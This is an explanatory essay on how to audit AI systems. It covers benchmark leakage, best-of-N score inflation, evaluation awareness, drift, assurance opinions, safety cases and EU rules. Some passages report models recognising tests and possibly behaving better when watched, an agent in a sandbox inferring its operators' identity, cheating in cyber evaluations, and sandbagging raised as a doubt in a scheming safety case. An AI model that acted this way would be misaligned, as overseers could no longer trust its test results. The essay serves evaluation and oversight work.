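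The most direct remedy is to keep the test questions from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that runs models on withheld data. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it, while model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty.

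The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from one model, though NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports an initial focus on models that handle both images and text. NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, and says a result is not an endorsement.

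Withholding the questions prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could publish the faults in SWE-bench Verified, and others could confirm them, because the problems were public. If NIST's withheld data contain a wrong reference answer, only people with access can find it. Giving an independent reviewer access would reduce the risk that such mistakes go unnoticed.

The hospital's letters have never been public, so the main danger is that the seller has trained its tool on letters from the trial. All the letters in the sample date from after 1 July, when the auditor saved the settings of version 4.1, so the model can't have learned from them unless the seller has changed it since then.

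### The best of many attempts

Even withheld questions are little protection if a developer can submit one version after another and publish only the best score. Suppose the seller has several versions of its tool, and every one of them produces a summary without a serious error exactly 95 percent of the time. It tests each on a different random sample of 400 letters and shows the hospital only the winner. Under the two-sided rule, a version needs 389 passes for a "supported" verdict. One version has about a 2 percent chance of that by luck. With N versions, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

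1 − (1 − 0.019)ᴺ

| Equal versions tested | Average best score | Chance that at least one is "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 96.2 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 | 96.6 percent | 17 percent |
| 27 | 97.0 percent | 40 percent |

None of the versions is better than the others, and every individual calculation is correct. The confidence interval around the winning score is misleading because its formula assumes that the seller ran one test. If the versions had all summarised the same 400 letters, their scores would tend to rise and fall together, so the inflation would be smaller.

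Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a score, much like a chess rating. A model with a 50-point lead over another should beat it about 57 percent of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64 percent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test unreleased models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions in early 2025, before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. Meta's total was 43 when the site's separate leaderboard for images is included. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 versions then made one of them public in second place.

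In the researchers' simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which doesn't match. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, an AI company where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

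The site's operators disputed much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes arrive. It adds that any company may test several versions, as far as capacity allows, and that the two copies' scores differ by no more than ordinary statistical noise. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. They argue that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

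A simple formula shows where the two sides differ. For equally good models, the best of N scores exceeds the true score by roughly:

m × standard error of one score

Here m is about 0.6 for two models, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. After 3,000 votes, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equal models would gain about 14 points from luck, which is close to LMArena's figure. The identical copies had larger standard errors of about 11 points, so a gap of 17 or more points between them would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. To gain 50 points from 20 versions, a company would need some versions that voters really prefer to others.

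So the operators are probably right that luck alone adds little once a model has thousands of votes. But a company that can try 27 versions still has an advantage over one that enters a single model, and the version that Arena's voters prefer may be no better at other work. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena conversations produced relative gains of up to 112 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed test that resembles Arena, but little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain is weak evidence about Arena itself.

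Testing the winning version again on new cases helps show whether it won by luck. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several private versions, but it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The clinic-letter auditor can likewise draw another 400 letters and test the seller's chosen version on them. A version whose true rate is 95 percent would again have only a 2 percent chance of passing. If a second test is too expensive, the auditor can ask how many versions the seller tried and divide the accepted risk of error by that number, which makes the pass mark stricter.

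### Special test conditions

Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal is the best-known example of a product performing differently under test. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and switched the full pollution controls on only during them. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. A BMW in the same study met the limit on most routes, so road driving alone could not explain the excess. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted using the software and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

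The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating them would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by measuring the same cars in ordinary use. Since 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test.

Test conditions can also distort a result by accident. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes OpenAI models' attempts to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in unaided in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

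Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes at an estimated cost of $50. This result implies, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate above about 78 percent under the conditions of the test. Those conditions were unusual because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start by granting it extra access.

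How much each condition matters depends on the claim. Testers are right to switch off the safeguards if the claim is that the model has the skill to break into a well-protected network, because safeguards could hide that skill. The same test provides little evidence that a criminal could do this with the public version. It also had no defenders, so its result is a poor guide to attacks on companies that watch their networks.

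The setup error weakens even the claim about skill, because readers can't tell from the success count how many runs depended on the extra access. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same access and still failed, the error doesn't explain the difference between the models. Repeating the runs without the extra access would show whether GPT-6.2 Astra needed it. Because the institute disclosed the error, readers can give the 12 successes less weight.

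The phrase "every completed run" also needs explaining. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Leaving that run out is reasonable, but a report should disclose the omission, because the strictest count would be 11 out of 12.

Test conditions can also make a system look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that standard tests limit how much computing power an agent can use, and that raising the limit changes the measured ability. A test with a low limit could therefore miss a dangerous skill that a user with more computing power would find.

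### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect a test, but a language model may detect one without being programmed to, because test cases often look artificial. This makes the test results unreliable as evidence if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, but not if it behaves as it always does.

In the 2025 paper *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for random guessing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reported that the model said it might be in a test in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity linked to that suspicion, the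 model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The two kinds of figure can't be compared directly, because Needham and colleagues asked the models whether they were in a test, while Anthropic counted how often its model raised the subject unprompted. The 13 percent probably also underestimates how often the model recognized a test, since a model can suspect one without saying so.

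More recent evidence shows how much an agent can learn from its test environment. In April 2026, the UK institute ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. This does not show that the agent changed its behaviour because of what it found.

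An auditor can calculate how much recognition might matter. Suppose a model fails in 6 of 300 test runs, or 2 percent. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so all six failures come from the other runs. If r is the share of runs it recognises, its failure rate in ordinary use would be:

observed failure rate ÷ (1 − r)

The rate rises to only 2.3 percent when r is 13 percent, but to 4 percent when r is 50 percent and 10 percent when r is 80 percent. The same reasoning weakens a result with no failures. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1 percent, but if the model recognised half of them as tests, only 150 count and the bound is 2 percent. If it recognised them all, the test provides no evidence about ordinary use.

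To see whether recognising a test affects the model's behaviour, the auditor can compare the runs in which the model mentioned a test with the others. A difference is a warning sign but not proof, because the tasks that prompt the remark may also be easier or stranger than the rest. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use is more convincing. Tests built from real cases also contain fewer clues that they are tests, which is another reason to use real clinic letters sent from an ordinary customer's account.

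Auditors should review what an agent did as well as its score. An agent that reaches the goal by a shortcut the testers didn't intend may not have the skill the score is supposed to measure. In July 2026, the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber skills.

### Change after the test

According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because companies change models and the software around them, and users change their habits. Auditors can therefore state in their report when its conclusion expires.

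The most obvious reason test results may not carry over to real use is that the model has been updated. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute later tested a newer version under the same name, which succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if nothing had changed. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A buyer who relied on the April result would probably have underestimated the newer version.

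A system can also go wrong when nobody has changed it. *Drift* is a gradual or sudden change in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. For example, when COVID-19 reached US hospitals in early 2020, their mix of patients changed quickly. Wong, Singh and other researchers counted the alerts from Epic's sepsis algorithm at 24 hospitals in the weeks before and after the first cases. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9 to 21 percent. The hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients but 43 percent more alerts a day. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

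The count revealed the change within weeks, without anyone reviewing patient records. It didn't show whether the algorithm had become less accurate, because many of the new patients were seriously ill and some had sepsis. To find that out, the researchers would have had to check which alerts were right.

The hospital with the clinic-letter tool could monitor it in the same two stages. Software can track the length of the letters, the number of medicines in each and the length of the summaries, and alert staff when these figures drift from those in the test. This takes little work, but it won't detect if the tool starts getting doses wrong in summaries of the usual length, so clinicians also have to keep scoring samples.

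Suppose the tool's true pass rate is 97 percent, and clinicians score 100 random summaries a month. They would find three errors a month on average. If the hospital investigates whenever there are nine or more, it will have a false alarm about once in 26 years. But if the pass rate falls to 93 percent, each month's sample has a 27 percent chance of setting off the alarm. Detection would take nearly four months on average, and by then the clinics would have sent more than 500 summaries with a serious error. Scoring 400 summaries a month, with the alarm set at 23 errors, would raise the chance of detection in the first month to about 86 percent.

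When the seller announces an update, the hospital can check it before the next monthly sample by running the 400 saved letters through the new version and having clinicians compare the old and new summaries of each letter. Because the letters are the same, any difference comes from the tool, the ordinary variation in its output or the clinicians' judgment. The hospital should also have clinicians score summaries of new letters, because the saved ones can't reveal a change in how doctors write, and a seller who has seen them could tune the tool to them.

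## Weighing the evidence and stating a conclusion

The clinic-letter file contains a pass rate, 19 disputed scores and a record of the tool's settings. Suppose the auditor also finds that one week of the seller's log is missing. The hospital still needs a single conclusion. Accountants have standard ways of drawing one from mixed evidence, and AI auditors can borrow most of them.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

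The two levels of assurance in the IAASB's ISAE 3000 differ in how much risk of error they allow. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of approving a materially wrong claim acceptably low. The practitioner then states a positive conclusion, for example that the seller's statement is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. If they find something, they have to investigate until it is clear whether the claim is wrong.

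A limited engagement on the clinic letters might involve interviewing the seller's staff, comparing results month by month, and having clinicians score 40 summaries. If the tool made serious errors in 10 percent of its summaries, twice what the seller promised, a sample of 40 would still contain two or fewer of them about 22 percent of the time. The auditor might then truthfully report having seen nothing to suggest that the tool fell short of the seller's promise. The auditor therefore has to state in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

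Neither reasonable nor limited assurance corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB says that assurance can't ordinarily be quantified, and that limited assurance can range from slightly more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable. So reasonable assurance does not mean 95 percent confidence, which accounts only for chance in sampling. It also falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose are a separate scale, which also covers access and time.

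### Materiality

An error is *material* if it could change a reader's decision. For the clinic letters, clinicians judge whether an error in a summary could change a patient's treatment, and the auditor judges whether an error in the seller's figures could change the hospital's decision to buy.

Suppose the seller had run the test itself and reported 392 passes out of 400, three more than the two-sided rule requires. An auditor rechecks the work and finds that the seller's clinicians missed two serious errors and that the seller counted two failed runs as passes. Correcting either mistake alone leaves 390 passes, which is still enough, but correcting both leaves 388, which is too few to support the claim. The IAASB therefore requires practitioners to list every uncorrected error that is not clearly trivial, and to judge the errors together as well as one by one.

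An omission can be material even if every number is right. If the seller had left out the kidney clinic without saying so, its pass rate could be correct and still mislead a hospital with many kidney patients.

### Four kinds of opinion

*ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report* contains the main rules on how an auditor words a conclusion. It applies to financial statements, but ISAE 3000 has nearly the same conclusions for other subjects. The choice of conclusion depends on whether the auditor has found an error or lacks evidence, and on whether the problem is *pervasive*. A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the subject, a substantial proportion of it, or something fundamental to readers' understanding.

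| Opinion | Condition | Clinic-letter example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Enough evidence, and no material error | The whole interval is at or above 95 percent, and the records are complete |
| Qualified | A material error, or a gap in the evidence that could hide one, but not a pervasive one | The claim holds except for one small clinic |
| Adverse | Enough evidence of an error that is material and pervasive | The whole interval is below 95 percent |
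| Disclaimer | Too little evidence, and the possible errors are material and pervasive | The seller has no record of which version wrote any summary |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor writes "except for the effects of" after finding an error, and "except for the possible effects of" when evidence is missing. ISA 705 rules out phrases such as "subject to" because they are not clear or forceful enough.

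When managers refuse access, the auditor first asks them to reconsider. If they still refuse, the auditor informs the company's board and looks for other ways to get the evidence. If there are none, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, unless the possible errors are pervasive. In that case, the auditor withdraws from the audit or, if that is not possible, disclaims an opinion.

Brundage and colleagues cite ISA 705 in support of drawing "adverse inferences" from an unjustified refusal, but the standard is more cautious than that. A refusal may lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud, but an adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong. This requirement protects a company that has an innocent reason for refusing, but it also lets a company avoid an adverse opinion by hiding bad results. The disclosure rules partly close this loophole, because the auditor must explain why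 evidence was missing and still report any material errors found elsewhere.

### The opinion on the clinic letters

The seller's log has no entries for 10 to 16 August, so the auditor can't confirm that version 4.1 wrote the summaries of 31 sampled letters. One of those summaries had a serious error. The score sheets show two more problems. The first two clinicians both failed five summaries and disagreed on 19 others. A third clinician failed seven of those 19, bringing the total to 12 errors. Seven of the 12 errors were in summaries of letters by the same two doctors.

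| Problem | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Luck of the draw | The interval runs from 94.8 to 98.3 percent |
| Errors concentrated among a few doctors | For doctors outside the test, the interval might be about 93.7 to 98.6 percent |
| Disputed scores | There are 5 errors if both clinicians must agree, and 24 if one clinician's mark is enough |
| Missing log | Without the 31 letters, the interval runs from 94.7 to 98.3 percent |

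The figures for doctors outside the test assume about ten letters per doctor and a correlation of 0.1. They don't affect the agreed claim, which covers only the letters on the hospital's list.

The scoring rule matters more. If an error had counted only when both clinicians marked it, the interval would have been 97.1 to 99.5 percent, which would have supported the claim. But the parties had agreed in advance that a third clinician would decide when the two disagreed.

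The auditor should report these problems separately, because the effect of a missing log cannot be calculated in percentage points. On its own, the missing week would justify only a qualified opinion, since it affects about 8 percent of the sample. The interval is the larger problem, because it includes 95 percent with or without that week. The verdict under the agreed rule is therefore "undecidable", and the closest accounting equivalent is a disclaimer.

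Before disclaiming, an auditor should try to get more evidence. Here that would mean a new test of about 810 letters, if the true pass rate is 97 percent. If the hospital decides not to pay for one, the opinion might read:

> **Disclaimer of conclusion**
>
> The auditor expresses no conclusion on the claim that at least 95 percent of version 4.1's summaries contain no clinically significant error. The evidence neither supports nor contradicts this claim. Clinicians scored summaries of 400 letters, drawn at random from those sent from July to September 2026. They found such errors in 12, so 97 percent passed (95 percent confidence interval: 94.8 to 98.3). A third clinician decided 19 disputed scores. Seven errors were in summaries of two doctors' letters, so results may differ for other doctors. One week of the seller's log is missing, and the auditor could not confirm which version wrote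 31 summaries. The auditor did not examine scanned or handwritten letters, other clinics, or effects on patients. This report expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the seller changes the model, instructions or settings, the hospital adds a clinic, or a monthly check of 100 summaries finds nine or more such errors.

A full report under ISAE 3000 would also name the criteria, each party's responsibilities and the ethical rules the auditor follows, and would be signed and dated.

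The disclaimer comes first because a seller could easily quote the second paragraph as "independently tested at 97 percent". ISA 705 addresses a similar risk. Auditors of financial statements who disclaim an opinion normally may not add a section on other key audit matters, because it could make the accounts look more credible than they should.

The expiry terms go beyond ISAE 3000, which does not require a practitioner to do further work after the date of the report. Brundage and colleagues want each AI certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a material change. The clinic-letter opinion avoids this problem by treating any change to the model, instructions or settings as material. Its fixed expiry date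 covers slower changes that the monthly check might miss.

### Safety cases

One test was enough to examine the clinic-letter claim, but a claim that a model is safe to deploy depends on many findings of different kinds. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that standards for railways and cars already require one.

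The argument starts with a top claim and breaks it down into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. In outline, it runs as follows:

- **Top claim:** the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.
  - **What such harm would require:** the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. The evidence is published research and the company's analysis of threats.
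  - **What the model lacks:** it does not have both abilities. The evidence is its poor performance on test tasks that stand in for the real abilities.

If both smaller claims are true, the top claim follows. Anyone who doubts a step can record the doubt as a *defeater*, attached to the claim it would undermine. One such doubt is that the model might have deliberately done badly on the tests. The developer then has to answer the doubt, change the system, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

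A team of six led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months examining this argument for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised it as unusually explicit but found a weakness in the claim about stealth. Google DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers pointed to two cases in which no one needed stealth: the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and a bad software release in 2012 that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

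The examples are imperfect because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and because both events were accidents, whereas a saboteur might have to hide the purpose of a change. But they show that a single harmful change can get past ordinary controls, and the developer had supported its claim with little more than an analogy to human employees.

The reviewers expressed the strength of the evidence in words, on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The stealth tests gave *moderate* confirmation that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only *weak* confirmation that it lacked such stealth in real use. The two reviewers found the process valuable, though its outputs "were not directly useful".

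### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which reported in 2009. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes his verdict that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish", missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. According to MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review found that the use of safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

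Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, warns more generally that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that a regulator who reads their argument may adopt the same way of thinking instead of challenging it. Hobbs reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this confirmation bias.

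Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin (2014) of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it badly. The question is a fair challenge to anyone who blames safety cases alone, since every kind of approval relies on people judging evidence. But a good safety record in aviation would not prove that its engineers are free of bias, because other safeguards may catch their mistakes.

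The most practical reply is to assign someone to argue the opposite. Barrett's team followed Leveson's own advice and tried to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy. They wrote three *counter-cases*, structured arguments against the developer's conclusion. In one, they argued that tests of behaviour can't establish that a dangerous ability is absent. The team also recommends that reviewers judge the risks for themselves before reading the developer's assessment. Their review found important objections, but no second team reviewed the same case without these methods, so it is unclear how much the methods contributed.

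### Putting a number on confidence

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes qualitative assessments of confidence, which rely on expert judgment and defeaters, from quantitative ones. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the quantitative kind on part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each:

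overall confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × c₇

With 95 percent confidence in every component, overall confidence is only about 70 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, each component needs about 99.3 percent, or about 99.95 percent if the argument has 100 such components.

A simpler method adds up the doubts about each component. Seven doubts of 0.7 percent each come to about 5 percent, so overall confidence is at least 95 percent, even if the components are not independent. Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence, but they add much less if they rely on the same tests, just as AI reviewers add much less if they are built on the same model.

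The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts so that other people could repeat the estimates, but such a panel may make the same mistake every time. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. Supporters usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. For now, these calculations are better for showing which doubts matter most than for justifying a figure such as 95 percent.

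A newer concern is that the people who approve a system may not understand its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that developers work under time pressure and increasingly use AI to write documents, so a coherent safety case no longer proves that anyone has thought it through. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and that they record what they don't understand. They have worked through the method on two scenarios but have not yet tried its tests on real decision-makers.

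### What people call an audit

Many published "audits" of AI would not meet the accountants' standards. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits of *system integration*, meaning how the parts of an AI system work with each other, their surroundings and other AI systems. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58, accepting each document's own use of "audit".

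Most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. Nearly three-quarters were internal, often because only insiders had the necessary access. Fewer than half of the documents used the word "auditor", and fewer than 5 percent (at most two of the 58) referred to an established standard or certification. The intended assessments covered 33 different qualities. Some were presented as assessments of a whole system but measured only the model inside it.

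Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits are closer to evaluations than to formal audits. That seems right, although the figures describe research better than commercial practice. The searches date from November 2024 and covered mainly academic databases. About two-thirds of the documents proposed or discussed a method instead of applying an existing one, so many had no finished audit for an independent person to carry out.

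Even careful writers use "audit" differently. Kim and colleagues reserve it for checks of a system's results, usually after release, and use "assurance" for work that also examines the system's development. Under ISAE 3000, an assurance engagement need not cover both results and development. A buyer who receives an "audit report" therefore has to check who did the work, which criteria they used and what level of assurance they gave. If the report names no criteria, the buyer can't tell which requirements the system met.

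## How regulators use test evidence

Regulators apply rules to thousands of sellers, whereas a hospital can choose its own criteria and reject a system if a test is inconclusive. Regulators' rules determine when test evidence must exist, who produces it and who sees it. The table compares three common approaches.

| Approach | Example | When the evidence must exist | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
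| Evidence before sale | EU AI Act | Before the system goes on the market | The provider, sometimes an outside assessor, and authorities that ask |
| Published audit | New York City's hiring-tool law; EU Digital Services Act | Within the year before use, or every year | Anyone, in a summary or an edited version |
| Proof after a claim | US advertising law | Before the seller makes the claim | The agency, if it investigates |

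### Evidence before sale in the EU

Most of the evidence requirements in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas such as hiring, education, credit or law enforcement, and others because they are part of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The requirements fall mainly on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

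The Act sets no minimum accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, which reproduces the legal text, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use, so it can't avoid scrutiny by publishing no figure, as Workado could have done in the United States. But Article 15 doesn't require a sample size or a confidence interval. A provider could declare 95 percent accuracy after a system answers 380 of 400 questions correctly (a Wilson interval of 92 to 97 percent) or 19 of 20 (76 to 99 percent).

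An inspector would find the test evidence in the technical documentation, which the provider must write before the system goes on the market and keep up to date, according to *Article 11 Technical documentation*, Springlex's unofficial copy of the law. The documentation must include the test methods and data, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, and dated and signed test reports. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

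High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. They must keep the technical documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*.

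Three years after a sale, an inspector could therefore read the provider's test report but might find no record of how the system treated a particular job applicant. An authority could argue that six months is too short for a hiring tool if applicants have longer than that to challenge a rejection. The Act also doesn't expressly require tamper-evident logs. A log that the provider alone controls gets an evidence grade of 1 out of 3 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

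### Who assesses the system

*Conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. A *notified body* is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* page gives the rules for the listed uses, and the 2026 amendment updated the rules for products.

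| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | The provider |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body |

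In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that the product meets EU requirements. Because nobody outside the company has to repeat a test, the evidence behind a hiring tool's CE mark may be only the developer's own results, which accountants would not call assurance.

A notified body looks more closely, examining the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It can also demand further tests, and it has to run suitable tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model. However, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so the commercial pressures on private auditors apply here too.

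The Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A "substantial modification" of any high-risk system already requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

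The clinic-letter tool would probably be high-risk in the EU if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. If it counted as office software, Article 15 would not require its seller to declare an accuracy figure.

### What harmonised standards prove

Words such as "appropriate" are hard to test against, so the EU relies on technical standards to fill in the detail. The Commission describes the procedure in a reply published by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once cited, the standard is *harmonised*, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements.

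The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can still show that a product does not meet them. It also depends on the company having followed the standard, which someone may need to check.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to get this far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by two of the standards bodies, called it harmonised in July. But its legal effect began on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The standard mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It covers how a company controls its development work, so a provider could follow it and still sell an inaccurate product.

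The other standards are less advanced. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their status on 10 July.

| Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management; cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished; new vote to follow |
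| Bias; data quality | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

The list doesn't include accuracy. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, names a separate draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, in its non-binding guide for companies. Until the EU cites such a standard, a provider has to make its own case that its metric, sample and threshold are appropriate.

Providers of biometric systems can assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy and logging. Those standards are still missing, and EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation instead. If the high-risk rules applied today, companies selling face recognition would therefore need a notified body. Once the standards are available, companies that follow them can assess themselves.

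### The new dates and the case for delay

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. For AI in machinery, the Commission will instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

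Lawmakers' two main reasons were that the standards were late and that the national authorities and the arrangements for outside assessment were late too. The law firm Cooley reports that industry and member states had complained that companies could not tell how to demonstrate conformity. The complaint has some merit. If every provider chose its own meaning of "appropriate", authorities in 27 countries might judge the same evidence differently, and a company might pay for tests that the eventual standard made useless.

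The Commission wanted to start the duties only after confirming that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that the Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and slow work on the standards no longer postpones the duties automatically, but the duties could also start before the standards are ready.

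In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities were concerned that postponement would weaken fundamental rights protections while AI was spreading quickly. For listed uses, the delay gives providers 16 more months before they must document their tests under the Act, and during that time their systems may turn people down for jobs or loans.

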